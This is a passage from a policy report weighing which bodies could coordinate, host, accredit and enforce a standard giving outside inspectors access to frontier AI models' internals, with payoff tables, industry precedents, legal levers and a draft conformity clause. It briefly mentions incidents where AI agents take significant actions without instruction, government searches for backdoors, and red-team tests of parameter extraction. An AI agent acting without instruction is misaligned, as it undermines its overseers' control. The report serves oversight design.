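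Bau and colleagues wanted a working group inside NIST. NIST cannot regulate AI companies. It usually asks for comments, holds workshops and circulates drafts, then publishes a final text that is voluntary for companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide, took about 18 months from the first request for comments in July 2021.

NIST also runs competitions. In 1997 it invited cryptographers to propose a new encryption method, and they submitted 15 designs and spent years trying to break one another's. A Belgian design won and became a federal standard in 2001. A competition would also suit the access interface well. NIST could publish a set of reference experiments, invite designs that compete with NDIF's, and let outsiders try to extract model parameters despite each design's egress limit. This would also address the concern that the "NDIF standard" is one supplier's bid. It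 need not take four years, since a workable interface doesn't have to last for decades as a cipher does.

Federal law favours standards that outsiders help to write. Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, federal agencies must use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical, and an agency that uses its own standard instead has to explain why. Circular A-119, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), defines such a body by five features:

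- openness to anyone with an interest
- balance, so that no single interest dominates
- due process
- a way to appeal
- consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity

These rules bind agencies, not companies, and they don't require anyone to create a standard. They matter to drafters who want federal agencies to adopt their standard later. If a few developers negotiate a standard in private, agencies may still use it, but it doesn't get the preference given to consensus standards. Under the consensus rule, one developer can't block a standard by voting against it, but that developer can still refuse to open its model, which nobody else can supply.

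#### What the government did with the memo

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, four months after the memo. The plan recommended an interpretability research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF) as partners. It also recommended a hackathon at which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security. This gave Bau and colleagues part of what they wanted on research, but the plan did not propose a NIST working group on interpretability, a common interface or any measure to open closed models to outsiders.

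CAISI did gain access to frontier models for itself. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute became CAISI in 2025, and Hurel and colleagues note that its mandate shifted that year towards national security, including the search for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, bringing the number of developers with agreements to at least five.

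The May agreements let officials from across the government test models through CAISI, sometimes in classified settings. Cybersecurity Dive found it unclear which testing standards CAISI would use. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, argued there that CAISI has to publish what it tests for as well as whom it tests with. NIST later took down its announcement.

None of this produced an access standard. The agreements give access to the government, and the announcements don't specify an interface, a view of a model's internals or a way for other inspectors to apply. NIST's later work doesn't set a standard for access either. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes a platform, launched in July 2026, that provides exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas. In October, CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity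 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without instruction. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists drills, mechanisms for stopping an agent quickly and independent external auditors among the recommendations, but a developer could follow them without showing its auditor any of a model's activations.

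Still, the agreements could help whoever drafts the standard. Lawyers at five developers have already settled how a government body handles their unreleased models. If CAISI published a template of those terms with the companies' secrets removed, other inspectors could use it as a starting point.

#### The state of CAISI

The strongest argument for NIST is its long experience writing documents that rivals accept. Its main weakness is the state of CAISI, the centre that would do the work. An Associated Press article from November 2026, published by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The centre lost one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The centre also changed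 its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

The loss of independence is more serious than the turnover. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of models. According to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, it was reportedly told to stop in June. Some people quoted in the November article think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. They may be right, but an evaluator who found a fault in a favoured company's model would have good reason to doubt that a centre so close to the president would publish the finding.

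Publishing technical guidance seems safer than assessing particular companies, since the October practices were published while the assessments stayed secret. The evidence is therefore a weaker reason to doubt NIST's ability to convene people and write the standard than to doubt CAISI's ability to judge companies. NIST's older programme, which accredits testing laboratories in many industries, would be better suited to handling accreditation than CAISI.

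### The security agencies

Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI, issued in June 2026, set up a different route. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government asks to see these models before the "trusted partners" do, including firms that run critical infrastructure. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date.

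The arguments for this route are the agencies' experience protecting secrets and their speed. The NSA deals every day with the state attackers that RAND places at SL4 and SL5, and it already has buildings and cleared staff to handle material those attackers want. The agencies finished their framework in about eight weeks, while NIST's risk framework took 18 months.

However, their secrecy rules them out as general coordinators. Two hosts can't implement the same interface if neither may read its specification, and a doctoral student can't apply for a status whose criteria are unknown. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations have early access, and she expects that researchers and small firms will never have the standing to negotiate for it. The framework also covers only one danger, hacking, and the government's own tests of it, and was never meant to let outsiders study how a model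 works.

De Mooy concedes that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, and that some technical detail should stay secret. She points to export control, where the government has long published simple thresholds, such as encryption key length, but kept its assessment methods classified. An access standard could be divided the same way. The interface, egress limits and admission rules would be public, but the security agencies would keep secret the attacks they use to test a host's defences, because publishing them would only help a thief.

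A different objection, raised in a memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), is that the NSA helps set the benchmarks and also decides which models meet them, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. A mistake might delay a harmless model's release by weeks or let a dangerous model pass.

The federation wants federally funded research centres to carry out the assessments. These centres are non-profit or university-run institutions that work mainly for a government sponsor, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They would test the model and send a classified report, and the NSA's director would still decide. The memo compares this to FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors examine a service and agency officials decide whether to accept the risk. It estimates a cost of $30–75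 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards, which is at least twice CAISI's whole budget.

AI developers don't fund these centres, so the centres wouldn't lose funding by reporting a bad result for one. They are less independent of the government, because agencies with a role under the order sponsor all four centres the memo names. The proposal would make the verdicts more accurate, but the public couldn't check them because the reports would stay classified. The proposal also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners after a round of comments, which would do more for openness and cost much less.

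### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord is one page long, and each company promised to monitor its models, maintain an internal team to check that monitoring, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the whole process. The signatories also pledged to meet regularly to set best practices, so the accord could be a starting point for a shared standard.

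Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted that nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord. The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director will lead a working group on the accord, and that another member will build a system for laboratories to report breaches and jailbreaks. The White House's account of the meeting mentions no discussion of new laws or rules.

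A report to the president is due within 120 days, which would be mid-February 2027 if counted from the charter. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists "standards for advanced models" among the report's subjects. That gives drafters a chance to address access to models, but the report has so many subjects, from the water supply to civil liberties, that it may have little room for the inspection of activations.

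On 3 December the task force met the signatories and announced dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives them as follows:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
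| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditor is due up to a month before the company's own standards, which the auditor will presumably check. Six auditors could therefore apply six different tests and report that all six companies passed. The published milestones also don't specify what an auditor may see. The companies will need an answer when they negotiate with auditors, and a drafter could offer them the minimum clause.

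The strongest argument for the task force is that it can bring the leading companies together, as it did in December. But it is poorly suited to coordinating the standard in the long term, because its charter centres on a report due in 120 days and none of its four leaders comes from NIST or any other standards body.

Industry might coordinate the standard itself. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. Federal law requires most brokers to join the Authority, so it can fine them or expel them from the business, and the commission must approve most of its rules. An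 AI version without a similar law would be closer to a trade association. The stockbrokers' example supports Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, who argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can work but that safety and public trust will require the government's collaboration.

### Groups of developers and evaluators

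Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. Engineers from rival closed developers already meet there, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. If the forum adopted an interface, most major American developers would have a reason to build it.

The forum's weakness is that its members are the companies that would be inspected. Hurel and colleagues list three functions that the forum gives outside assessors: confirming that a developer's evaluations are sound, testing its claims with their own methods, and adding capacity when its staff can't do everything. All three start from the developer's own work. The list has no obvious place for researchers with questions the developer never thought of, and Bau and colleagues wanted a standard for those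 researchers.

AVERI, which tested Gemini inside an enclave, brings an auditor's perspective. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, leads it, and its staff have thought harder than most about which claims an audit can support. They could probably write a good first draft of the standard faster than any committee. But AVERI is small, new and dependent on donors, and it can't compel developers to take part. It also takes part in evaluations, so it would need to stop before it could accredit other evaluators.

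Of the three groups, only the AI Evaluator Forum has a published standard in use. It could add the minimum clause to a later version of AEF-1. Its members also know which kinds of access they have had to do without. Its drawback mirrors that of the Frontier Model Forum, because evaluators gain from every extra function that a standard guarantees but don't bear the loss if somebody steals the model. If the forum also accredited evaluators, it would be judging its own members, and established ones might be tempted to set conditions that newcomers can't meet.

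A joint committee of developers and evaluators might write a balanced standard, which neither group's forum could do alone. Developers would contribute knowledge of their own serving software, and evaluators would object when a security rule made an experiment impossible.

### Formal standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC) run a joint committee on AI, in which national delegations vote. IEEE works through committees of individuals or companies and requires 75 per cent approval in a final ballot. Unlike the newer groups, ISO/IEC and IEEE have rules on voting and appeals, procedures for revising a text, and names that purchasing departments recognise. A text approved through either process would have a strong claim to count as a consensus standard under Circular A-119.

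ISO and IEC also publish general rules for bodies that test, inspect, certify and accredit. Drafters could use these rules without waiting for a new AI standard. The rules for testing laboratories cover competence, impartiality and record-keeping, whatever the laboratory tests. An accreditation body that already applies them would need only an annex on model internals and someone who understands the subject.

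The main problem is that ISO usually takes around three years to produce a new standard. A committee that started when the March 2025 memo appeared might finish in 2028, and by then the access points it lists could belong to a kind of model that nobody builds anymore. The committee could put the interface's technical lists in a separate annex and revise that every few months, but the first edition would still be late.

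National voting in the joint committee creates another difficulty, because Chinese delegates take part and the memo presented its standard as a way to stay ahead of China. This hardly matters for the interface, since its specification would be public anyway. But American officials would be much less willing to negotiate how to protect model parameters in that committee.

Formal bodies can also produce a standard that does not help inspectors examine models. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including policies, responsibilities and internal reviews. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The certificate may be good evidence of orderly management, but it gave inspectors no new access to run experiments on Anthropic's models.

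### Neutral hosts

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), and since 2024 it has also run a pilot programme that gives researchers computing time and data for AI work. It has experience choosing among research proposals, and it has no model to sell. It looks weaker as a host for closed models, because their developers are unlikely to send parameters to a university cluster. Its funding is also uncertain. The White House proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half for 2026, though Congress kept most of it.

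The Department of Energy's national laboratories come closer to what a closed developer would accept. Some of them design nuclear weapons and have guarded secrets from foreign states for decades. They own some of the world's largest computers, and outside scientists already compete for time on several of these machines through peer review, much as inspectors would apply to the panel. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would deploy one of its closed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at three of the laboratories to use in their research. This was not an inspection, but it shows that a leading developer was willing to put its model's parameters on a machine outside its own cloud.

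The laboratories' security can also restrict access. The admission procedure allows the panel 10 working days, but a weapons laboratory may take months to clear a visitor and may turn away foreign researchers altogether. A laboratory without weapons work, such as Argonne in Illinois, could admit people more easily but would probably offer less protection. The laboratories are also becoming the developers' customers and partners. In December 2025 the Department of Energy named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the partners in its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. A laboratory that relies on a company's model for its own research might hesitate to annoy that company.

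### Jobs against bodies

The table gives a judgement of each candidate as it stood in December 2026.

| Body | Convening | Writing | Hosting | Accrediting | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, with CAISI | Strong | Strong | Weak, too little money | Strong in NIST's laboratory programme, weak in CAISI | No power |
| NSA and CISA | Weak, too secret | Useful for host security only | Possible for the government's own tests | Possible for host security | Little, since the order is voluntary |
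| Super Intelligence Force | Strong, but perhaps brief | Weak | None | None | Unclear |
| Frontier Model Forum | Possible, with evaluators as equals | Possible for the interface | None | Unsuitable | Weak |
| AVERI | Weak | Strong for a first draft | None | Possible if it stops evaluating | No power |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Possible, with developers as equals | Strong on independence | None | Unsuitable for its own members | No power |
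| ISO/IEC and IEEE | Strong but slow | Strong but slow | None | Supply rules for accreditors | No power |
| NSF, with NDIF | Possible | Possible for the interface | Good for open models | None | Only over those it funds |
| National laboratories | Weak | Weak | Strong | None | No power |

None of the candidates does well in the last column. Every route described here is voluntary, so a coordinator could enforce the standard only with the backing of a new law, a contract or a large customer.

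### A public arrangement and a private one

In a public arrangement, NIST convenes the drafters, runs a competition for the interface, and appoints the admission panel for fixed terms. Its laboratory programme accredits the security assessors. The NSA and CISA write the chapter on defending a host and test hosts against it in secret. A national laboratory hosts the closed models. The Federal Trade Commission, which can already act against deceptive claims, pursues developers that falsely say they comply.

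Politics is the easiest way for this arrangement to fail. CAISI has had one director leave within days and its reports have stopped, so a panel that depended on the same officials might approve only inspectors whom the White House liked. Fixed terms would help a little. It would be better for the standard to require the host to publish a list of every application, refusal and completed inspection, because everybody would notice if the list stopped. The arrangement could also fail quietly if no developer delivered a model, even after NIST had published an excellent text and the laboratory had set up its machines.

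In a private arrangement, the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Evaluator Forum convene a joint committee with equal votes and a chair who belongs to neither. They take legal advice first, because competitors who agree on common terms can violate antitrust law. AVERI writes the first draft, and IEEE turns it into a formal standard once hosts have tried it. Each developer hosts inspections on its own isolated machines, with enclaves to protect the inspector's tests. An existing accreditation body approves the security assessors and appoints the panel. Contracts make the rules enforceable, and a developer that breaks the rules loses its certificate.

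The danger is that developers can walk out, and evaluators need them to stay. Suppose four developers accept the minimum clause and the fifth refuses to let anyone read activations. The committee can keep the clause and lose the fifth developer, or make activations optional and keep all five. The second choice would look like progress to the public, but it would leave interpretability researchers in the same position as in March 2025. A two-grade certificate might prevent this. The fifth developer could earn the lower grade for black-box access, and its customers would see that others had earned the higher one.

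The private arrangement could start sooner, because evaluators and developers are already negotiating over access and the accord's deadlines give them a reason to hurry. The public one offers a better host and a panel with less to gain from pleasing developers, provided that the White House doesn't interfere. Drafters could start with the private arrangement and switch later. If the joint committee follows the five features in Circular A-119 from its first meeting and publishes its drafts, NIST could take over a text that hosts have already tested. If the committee holds closed meetings to save a few months, the consultation would probably have to start again.

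## Getting every developer to adopt it and checking that they comply

Neither arrangement works unless developers deliver their models, and a developer may hold back even if it expects everyone to gain from a standard. Hurel and colleagues describe the current deadlock, in which developers restrict access because they fear their secrets will leak, so evaluators lack the information they need for a good assessment. Better security reduces that fear, but some developer must still be the first to grant access.

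### Why a good standard can go unused

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to adopt the standard. The numbers are illustrative. Adopting takes 2 units of engineering time. A developer that adopts alone loses 2 more units, because inspectors publish its faults while its rival's stay hidden. The rival gains 1 from customers put off by those faults. If both adopt, each gains 6 from public trust and from tools that work on both models, for a net gain of 4 after engineering. Each cell gives A's result first.

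| | B adopts | B stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 4, 4 | −4, 1 |
| **A stays closed** | 1, −4 | 0, 0 |

A should adopt if it is sure that B will adopt, since it gets 4 rather than 1, and stay closed if it is sure that B will stay closed, since it gets 0 rather than −4. Both developers can therefore be stuck at 0 even though neither opposes the standard. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If *p* is the chance that B adopts, A expects 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*) from adopting and *p* from staying closed, so it should adopt only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

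The problem gets worse with more developers. If there are six and the benefits arrive only when all of them adopt, A needs a 57 per cent chance that the other five will all adopt. If they decide independently, A has to be about 89 per cent sure that each one will adopt.

If each developer is willing to adopt the standard as long as enough others do (an assurance game), its drafters can solve the problem with a trigger clause, under which the standard takes effect only once a set number of developers have signed. No developer then has to comply alone or gains by leaving afterwards.

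Now suppose the other payoffs stay the same, but a developer that stays closed while its rival adopts gets 6 instead of 1, because it benefits from the public's trust in the industry, learns from its rival's published faults and wins customers who value secrecy.

| | B adopts | B stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 4, 4 | −4, 6 |
| **A stays closed** | 6, −4 | 0, 0 |

Staying closed is now the better choice whatever the other developer does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Developers might sign an agreement with a trigger clause, but each would do better by breaking it. Somebody has to penalize holdouts. A penalty of 3 would turn the game back into an assurance game, because a holdout facing an adopter would get 3 instead of 6. A penalty above 4 would make adoption the better choice even for a developer that expected its rival to stay closed.

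Repeated interaction can sometimes replace the penalty. If A threatens to close for good once B cheats, B gains 2 in the first year and loses 4 every year after that. But this only works if A notices the cheating, and a deliberately slow interface is much harder to notice than an open refusal.

Developers probably face both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access fits an assurance game. The dispute over publication looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that keeps its own bad news private gains at its rival's expense. Drafters may therefore be able to get developers to adopt a common interface through coordination alone, but may have to compel them to accept the publication clause.

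### Three industries that adopted a standard

British banks opened their customers' accounts to other companies because the competition regulator ordered them to. In 2016 the regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found that the large banks faced too little competition. In February 2017 it ordered the nine largest to build a common interface through which customers could let other companies read their transactions or start payments. The banks also had to fund a new body, the Open Banking Implementation Entity, to coordinate the work and write the specifications. Five of the nine needed extra time after the January 2018 deadline, and five years later only six had finished the whole programme. By then about 7 million people and businesses used the service, and by spring 2025 more than 13 million did.

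Open Banking is an encouraging precedent because only a few companies had to adopt it, as with frontier AI. However, a bank customer consents to share her own records, and a leak exposes only her, whereas activations reveal information about a model that the developer uses to serve everyone. The CMA could also impose remedies after a market investigation, and no American regulator has completed such an investigation into access to AI models.

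American health records took longer. From 2009 the federal government paid hospitals and doctors to install electronic records, but many of the systems could not exchange data. In 2014 the standards organisation HL7 published a trial version of FHIR, a common interface for exchanging records. In December 2016 Congress banned "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology wrote the detailed rules. The ban took effect in April 2021, and makers of certified record software had to offer a FHIR interface by the end of 2022.

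Patients at most American hospitals can now fetch their records with an app of their choice. Enforcement has been weaker. Software makers risk fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the government could not begin imposing them until September 2023, and it does not appear to have announced one by the end of 2025. Health care was also an easier case than AI, because patients already had a legal right to their records and Washington pays for much of the country's health care, which gives it leverage over hospitals that it lacks over AI developers. The definition of the offence does carry over to AI. Congress banned interference in any form, so a vendor can't comply just by offering an interface that hardly works.

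The payment-card security standard needed no law. In December 2004 Visa, Mastercard and other card networks merged their separate security rules into one standard, and in 2006 they set up a council to maintain it. The networks bind banks by contract, and the banks bind shops. A shop that ignores the rules risks fines and could lose the ability to take cards, so nearly everyone adopted the standard. But Verizon, which sells assessments, found that only 27.9 per cent of the organisations it checked in 2019 had maintained full compliance. Thieves took 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in late 2013, about two months after assessors had certified it as compliant.

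Card networks lose money to fraud, and they control a service that shops can't do without. The nearest equivalents in AI are cloud companies and chipmakers, but several of them invest in developers or build models themselves. The card standard also only requires shops to protect data, while a standard for AI access would have to get developers to let researchers in as well.

### The levers available in late 2026

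No single body has the power to make every frontier developer adopt the standards and to check that they comply. Several laws and contracts could each provide part of that power, but most, like the White House accord, go no further than an audit.

| Lever | Status in December 2026 | Access to internals, or only an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal procurement | No general rule on access | Neither yet, though a contract could require both |
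| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Internals for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| European Commission's powers | Binding, enforceable since August 2026 | Internals, for the Commission and its experts |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, audits from 2028 | Audit |
| California SB 813 | Signed, voluntary for developers | Neither |
| California AB 1405 | Signed, binds auditors from 2029 | Neither |
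| Federal bills | Pending | Audit |
| Insurance | Private contracts | Usually an audit at most |
| Customers | Private contracts | Whatever they can negotiate |

#### Europe

The EU's code of practice comes closest to the minimum clause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the access that signatories should give outside evaluators may include activations, gradients, raw word scores, reasoning traces and the model version with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip outside evaluation if it has shown that the model is comparably safe to another, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The listed types of access are also only examples, so a signatory could argue that its evaluators don't need activations.

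The code's glossary, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, ties what is "appropriate" to best practice or the state of the art, and defines best practice as what providers of the most advanced models accept as best. If several large developers adopted an access standard, a regulator could therefore hold the others to it. Developers could also keep accepted practice low by all refusing access to activations.

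Developers don't have to sign the code, but those who do get a "presumption of conformity", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This means regulators will assume that a developer who follows the code complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta still refused to sign in July 2025.

The Commission's powers apply to signatories and non-signatories alike. Under *Article 92*, the European Commission may evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It laid down the procedure in a 2026 regulation. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that, under the draft, each decision requesting access would have to name the technical means, components and conditions. With a common interface, officials would not have to devise those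 terms for every case. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

#### Illinois and California

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that California and New York had already required such developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but not to undergo audits.

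Lawyers disagree about how far these laws amount to a national rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as largely harmonised and as a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls them a patchwork. The disagreement hardly matters for audits, because a developer that operates in Illinois needs one whatever the other states require.

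It is less clear what auditors can see. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a stage before the signed law, entitles them to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. However, the developer may require them to work on its premises and may forbid them to take notes or remove anything. Auditors check whether the developer complies with the act and its own published framework, which they can usually do with records and interviews. The text gives them no right to run experiments on a model's activations.

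A more promising provision of the same text requires a large developer to publish how it approaches national and international standards and the use of outside assessors, and then to comply with what it has published. If a developer states in its framework that it follows the access standard, the auditor must check that it does, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue, while a 3 per cent fine under the EU rules would be $15 million. In the game above, the Illinois penalty would probably be too small to stop a developer that gains a lot from holding out, though bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

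California took a softer approach in September with SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" competent to assess AI risks. No developer has to hire one or undergo an audit, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also calls the framework voluntary. The main incentive to take part is that if someone sues over harm from a model, a court can consider that the developer had an audit under a recognised standard, though the audit doesn't decide the case.

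The agency must publish its criteria by January 2028, after considering existing standards and convening working groups with engineers from competing companies. Drafters who want California to recognise the access standard should take part in those groups. The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must join a public register before conducting covered audits from 2029, and must avoid interests that would impair their independence. The summary includes no right to see a model's internals.

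Rules on auditors' pay also differ, which could cause problems for an auditor who works in several places. California and the Illinois text let developers pay auditors as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The EU code requires an independent evaluator not to depend financially on the developer. A small firm that earns most of its income from one developer might qualify to audit that developer in California but not under the EU code.

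#### Washington, insurers and customers

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their contracts, with the strictest ones for health and defence. Agencies could do this without a new law. Under a July 2025 executive order on political bias in AI systems, officials should avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights or other sensitive technical data. The minimum clause already protects the weights, but a vendor might argue that activations are sensitive technical data. A contract could avoid that dispute by requiring a certificate from an independent assessor, so the agency never receives the activations.

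Congress could go further, but the pending bills mostly concern audits and reporting. According to De Mooy, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would introduce transparency duties, independent audits and security testing. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Drafters who want researchers to have a right of access would need to get it added.

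Insurers can put a price on uncertainty. If an insurer covers a loss of $1 billion and estimates a 1 per cent chance of it each year, it has to charge at least $10 million a year to break even. If an inspection lowers that estimate to 0.8 per cent, the developer could save $2 million a year, enough to pay for a sizeable inspection team. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit cover from companies that sell frontier AI to the state. Two of the co-authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit from these measures. Insurers may also be satisfied with a black-box test, because they care about claims rather than science.

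Customers are in a similar position. A hospital wants to know whether it can rely on a model and has no use for the model's activations. It can ask for a certificate, but one hospital is unlikely to persuade a developer to get one. If a hundred banks required the same certificate in their contracts, they might have some of the card networks' power.

### Agreeing on terms without breaking antitrust law

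Developers are competitors, so an agreement between them on a standard is suspect under American antitrust law. Courts treat price-fixing as illegal in itself, but they usually judge technical standards under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A common interface should do well on that test because it lets outsiders do more than they could before.

Standards committees have still been caught misusing their position. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit brought 230 new members to a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association, which then voted 394 to 390 to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the plastic manufacturer could sue. In 1982 the court had upheld a verdict against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers because volunteers linked to one company had used the society's authority to cast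 doubt on a rival's safety device. The society was liable even though it had gained nothing.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies limited protection from antitrust suits. Courts must judge a body's standards work under the rule of reason. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of starting, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses rather than the usual triple damages. The body must have the five features listed in Circular A-119, which include balance and a right of appeal, so a private meeting of developers wouldn't qualify. The act also doesn't protect the companies that take part, and it doesn't cover unnecessary exchanges of information about prices and costs.

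Some clauses are therefore safer than others. "We will adopt if you adopt" is an agreement between rivals, but it is probably defensible because it leads to more access. A promise that nobody will offer more than the minimum would be much riskier, because it would stop developers from competing on openness. The standard should state that its requirements are only a minimum. Developers also shouldn't agree on what start-ups pay for access or which evaluators to turn away. The independent panel can make both decisions. Before they sign, the companies can ask the Justice Department for a written statement of its intentions.

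### Testing whether a developer complies

A public test suite can automatically do much of the checking when a developer claims to comply, starting with the reference experiments on an open-weight model. For the closed model, the suite can test whether the host's results are consistent with each other, even though nobody outside knows the right answers. If an experiment reads an activation and writes it back unchanged, the output should stay the same. The suite can also catch invented gradients by changing an activation slightly and checking that the score changes by the amount the gradient predicts. In the toy model of the first section, the gradient of the "Paris" score was 0.4, so raising the activation by 0.01 should raise the score by about 0.004.

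The standard also needs a reference implementation, an open program that does everything the text requires. When two hosts disagree about the text, they can check the program to see what the drafters meant. NDIF's software could be a starting point, but gaps in the text can go unnoticed if there is only one program, because its developers already know what the text was meant to say. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet protocols, expects at least two independent implementations before a protocol becomes a full standard, and the same condition is sensible here.

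Checking a host's security requires trial attacks. An assessor could hide a 10-gigabyte file of random numbers on the inspection machines in place of the parameters, so that the test puts no real model at risk. A hired team would then log in as an ordinary inspector and try to extract as much of the file as possible in 20 business days. Random numbers can't be compressed, so the amount recovered measures the leak exactly. The host fails if the team extracts more than the 200 megabytes allowed by the inspection budget.

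Tests go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that traditional standards change over years while AI capabilities change within months. They also warn that rigid rules encourage box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop for a lenient auditor. They suggest keeping the goals stable and the practices flexible. For this standard, the rights in the minimum clause could stay fixed for two years, while the lists of operations and access points change every six months. Hosts need time to switch versions, and the payment card industry allowed two years of overlap when it replaced version 3.2.1 of its rules with version 4.0. A certificate should also be suspended when the developer releases a new model, until the host has rerun the test suite.

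The assessors also need checking, since the developer often pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron. Among other methods, it would have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether she reaches the same conclusion.

A clause on conformity might read as follows, with the figures in square brackets for the drafters to settle.

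> **Conformity.** The host shall run the public test suite on every model it offers for inspection, before the first inspection and after each revision of the suite, and shall publish the results. An accredited assessor shall run further tests through ordinary inspector logins at least [4] times a year, without telling the host which logins are hers. An accredited team shall attack the host's limits at least once every [12] months. Every [3] months the host shall publish how many requests it received, refused and delayed, with its reasons, and inspectors may add their own account. The host shall not engage in any practice likely to interfere with an inspection unless it shows that a listed exception applies. If the host fails, the assessor shall publish the failure and allow [30] days for repair. After that she shall suspend the certificate, and after [90] days withdraw it. A host that claims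 to comply after losing its certificate accepts that the assessor will report it to the Federal Trade Commission and to any customer whose contract requires the certificate.

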